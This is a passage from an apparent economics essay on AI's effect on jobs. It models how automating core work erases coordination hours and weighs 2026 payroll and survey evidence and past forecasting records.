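The value of q depends on how much core work is automated and on b, the exponent that links coordination to the number of core workers. The comparisons of organisations gave values of b from 0.72 to 0.94, which are probably too high for automation, so 0.5 to 0.9 seems reasonable. If AI takes over 30 of every 100 hours, q is then between about 0.21 and 0.46. Multiplying by s gives 4 to 19 hours of erased coordination, a narrower range than the original 3 to 33.

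Nobody seems to have measured n, so the table shows several possibilities.

| Time spent instructing and checking, for each hour AI takes over | Change in hours if s = 0.20 and q = 0.21 | Change in hours if s = 0.40 and q = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 per cent cut | 17 per cent cut |
| 10 minutes | 1 per cent rise | 14 per cent cut |
| 20 minutes | 6 per cent rise | 9 per cent cut |
| 40 minutes | 16 per cent rise | 1 per cent rise |

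The two corrections cancel out when checking takes about 8 minutes per hour in the middle column and 37 in the right-hand one. A forecast based only on exposure predicts too much job loss if checking takes longer than that, and too little if it takes less time. Checking time should fall as AI becomes more reliable, so exposure forecasts that are too high today could become too low within a few years.

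The estimate of s comes from rough measurements, q is calculated from comparisons between organisations, and n is assumed. The formula also holds sales constant. If customers respond strongly to lower prices, the firm may employ as many people as before, whatever the values of s, q and n.

### Payroll and survey data in 2026

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses in records from the payroll company ADP, which covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

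Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and employment fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks instead of to help with them.

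Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. They found that young workers' employment fell by 18 points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. After they adjusted for the share of people with degrees in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant. That could mean that something else is hurting young graduates, or that AI affects graduates' jobs in particular. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. However, SIEPR notes that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in Britain.

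Anthropic's study of a national household survey also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though it could have missed an effect smaller than about one percentage point. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14 per cent compared with 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant.

These results count against the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, but its five-year window runs until May 2030. They are weak evidence about the range of hours, because coordination work can disappear only after AI has taken over much of the core work. Krass cites a 2026 survey in which eight out of ten senior executives said AI had not affected their organisation's employment or productivity. If that is right, most firms still have a q close to zero, and the only coordination effect they could notice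 is the extra work of using AI.

### Coordination-heavy occupations

If AI were already erasing coordination work, people who mainly coordinate should be doing worse than others whose jobs are equally exposed to AI. The ADP study cannot test this directly because it groups occupations by exposure, not by how much coordination they involve.

It found that employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Most managers are experienced workers, so this growth does not suggest a general collapse of coordinating jobs, though it is compatible with the cuts to management layers at particular companies.

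The effect on the number of managers may be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes. Young workers in the most exposed occupations held less than 6 per cent of jobs in 2022, and their employment fell by 11 per cent, a loss of about 0.6 per cent of all jobs. If each lost job had required five hours of supervision from a manager's 40-hour week, the supervision no longer needed would equal less than 0.1 per cent of all jobs.

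Another set of ADP figures looks more dramatic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nela Richardson has a rare window into how AI is changing work*, reports that administrative and support roles fell from 47.5 per cent of jobs in professional and business services in 2020 to 39.5 per cent in 2025. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, thinks AI is not the main reason for the decline of office work. The figures are also a poor measure of coordination, because the usual industry classification counts cleaners, security guards and temporary staff as "administrative and support" along with office clerks. A share can fall, too, when other jobs grow, as technical and scientific ones did here.

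Pay may be an even less reliable warning. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Krass describes, compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks over 40 years. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks were left with problem-solving that needs training, so their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks were left with counting and weighing, so their pay fell while their numbers rose.

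By the same reasoning, a project coordinator who no longer has to chase colleagues for updates would spend more time settling disputes between departments, which is harder to do well. Companies might then employ fewer coordinators and pay them more. In the ADP data, companies adjusted how many young people they employed, while base pay changed little, so a researcher who looked only at pay would have missed most of the change there too.

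### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI proof for one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

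Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for AI's score on the FrontierMath maths benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The same forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by about 20 points. Errors seem to grow with the length of the forecast, and most forecasts of job losses look several years ahead.

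Forecasts have more often overestimated job losses. Frey and Osborne put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation in 2017, but losses on that scale did not occur in the years that followed. Anthropic's study cites an earlier attempt to measure which jobs companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, yet most of them were still growing healthily a decade later. Both estimates measured what was technically possible, not when or whether employers would act on it.

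Todd was much too cautious in predicting AI's progress in mathematics and programming, but he was right, along with most other forecasters, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Job losses therefore will not necessarily arrive early just because AI's abilities did, but they could still arrive even though the economy has changed little so far.

Todd's record does justify assuming that AI will take over more core work, and sooner, than a cautious forecaster would have guessed in 2025. Suppose s is 0.30, b is 0.7 and people spend ten minutes instructing and checking for each hour that AI takes over. If AI does half of the core work, total hours fall by 41 per cent, and if it does three-quarters, they fall by 62 per cent. Coordination accounts for 6 points of the first figure and 10 of the second. Even with a perfect forecast of AI's abilities, forecasters would still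 have to measure b and checking time inside companies, as well as how customers respond.
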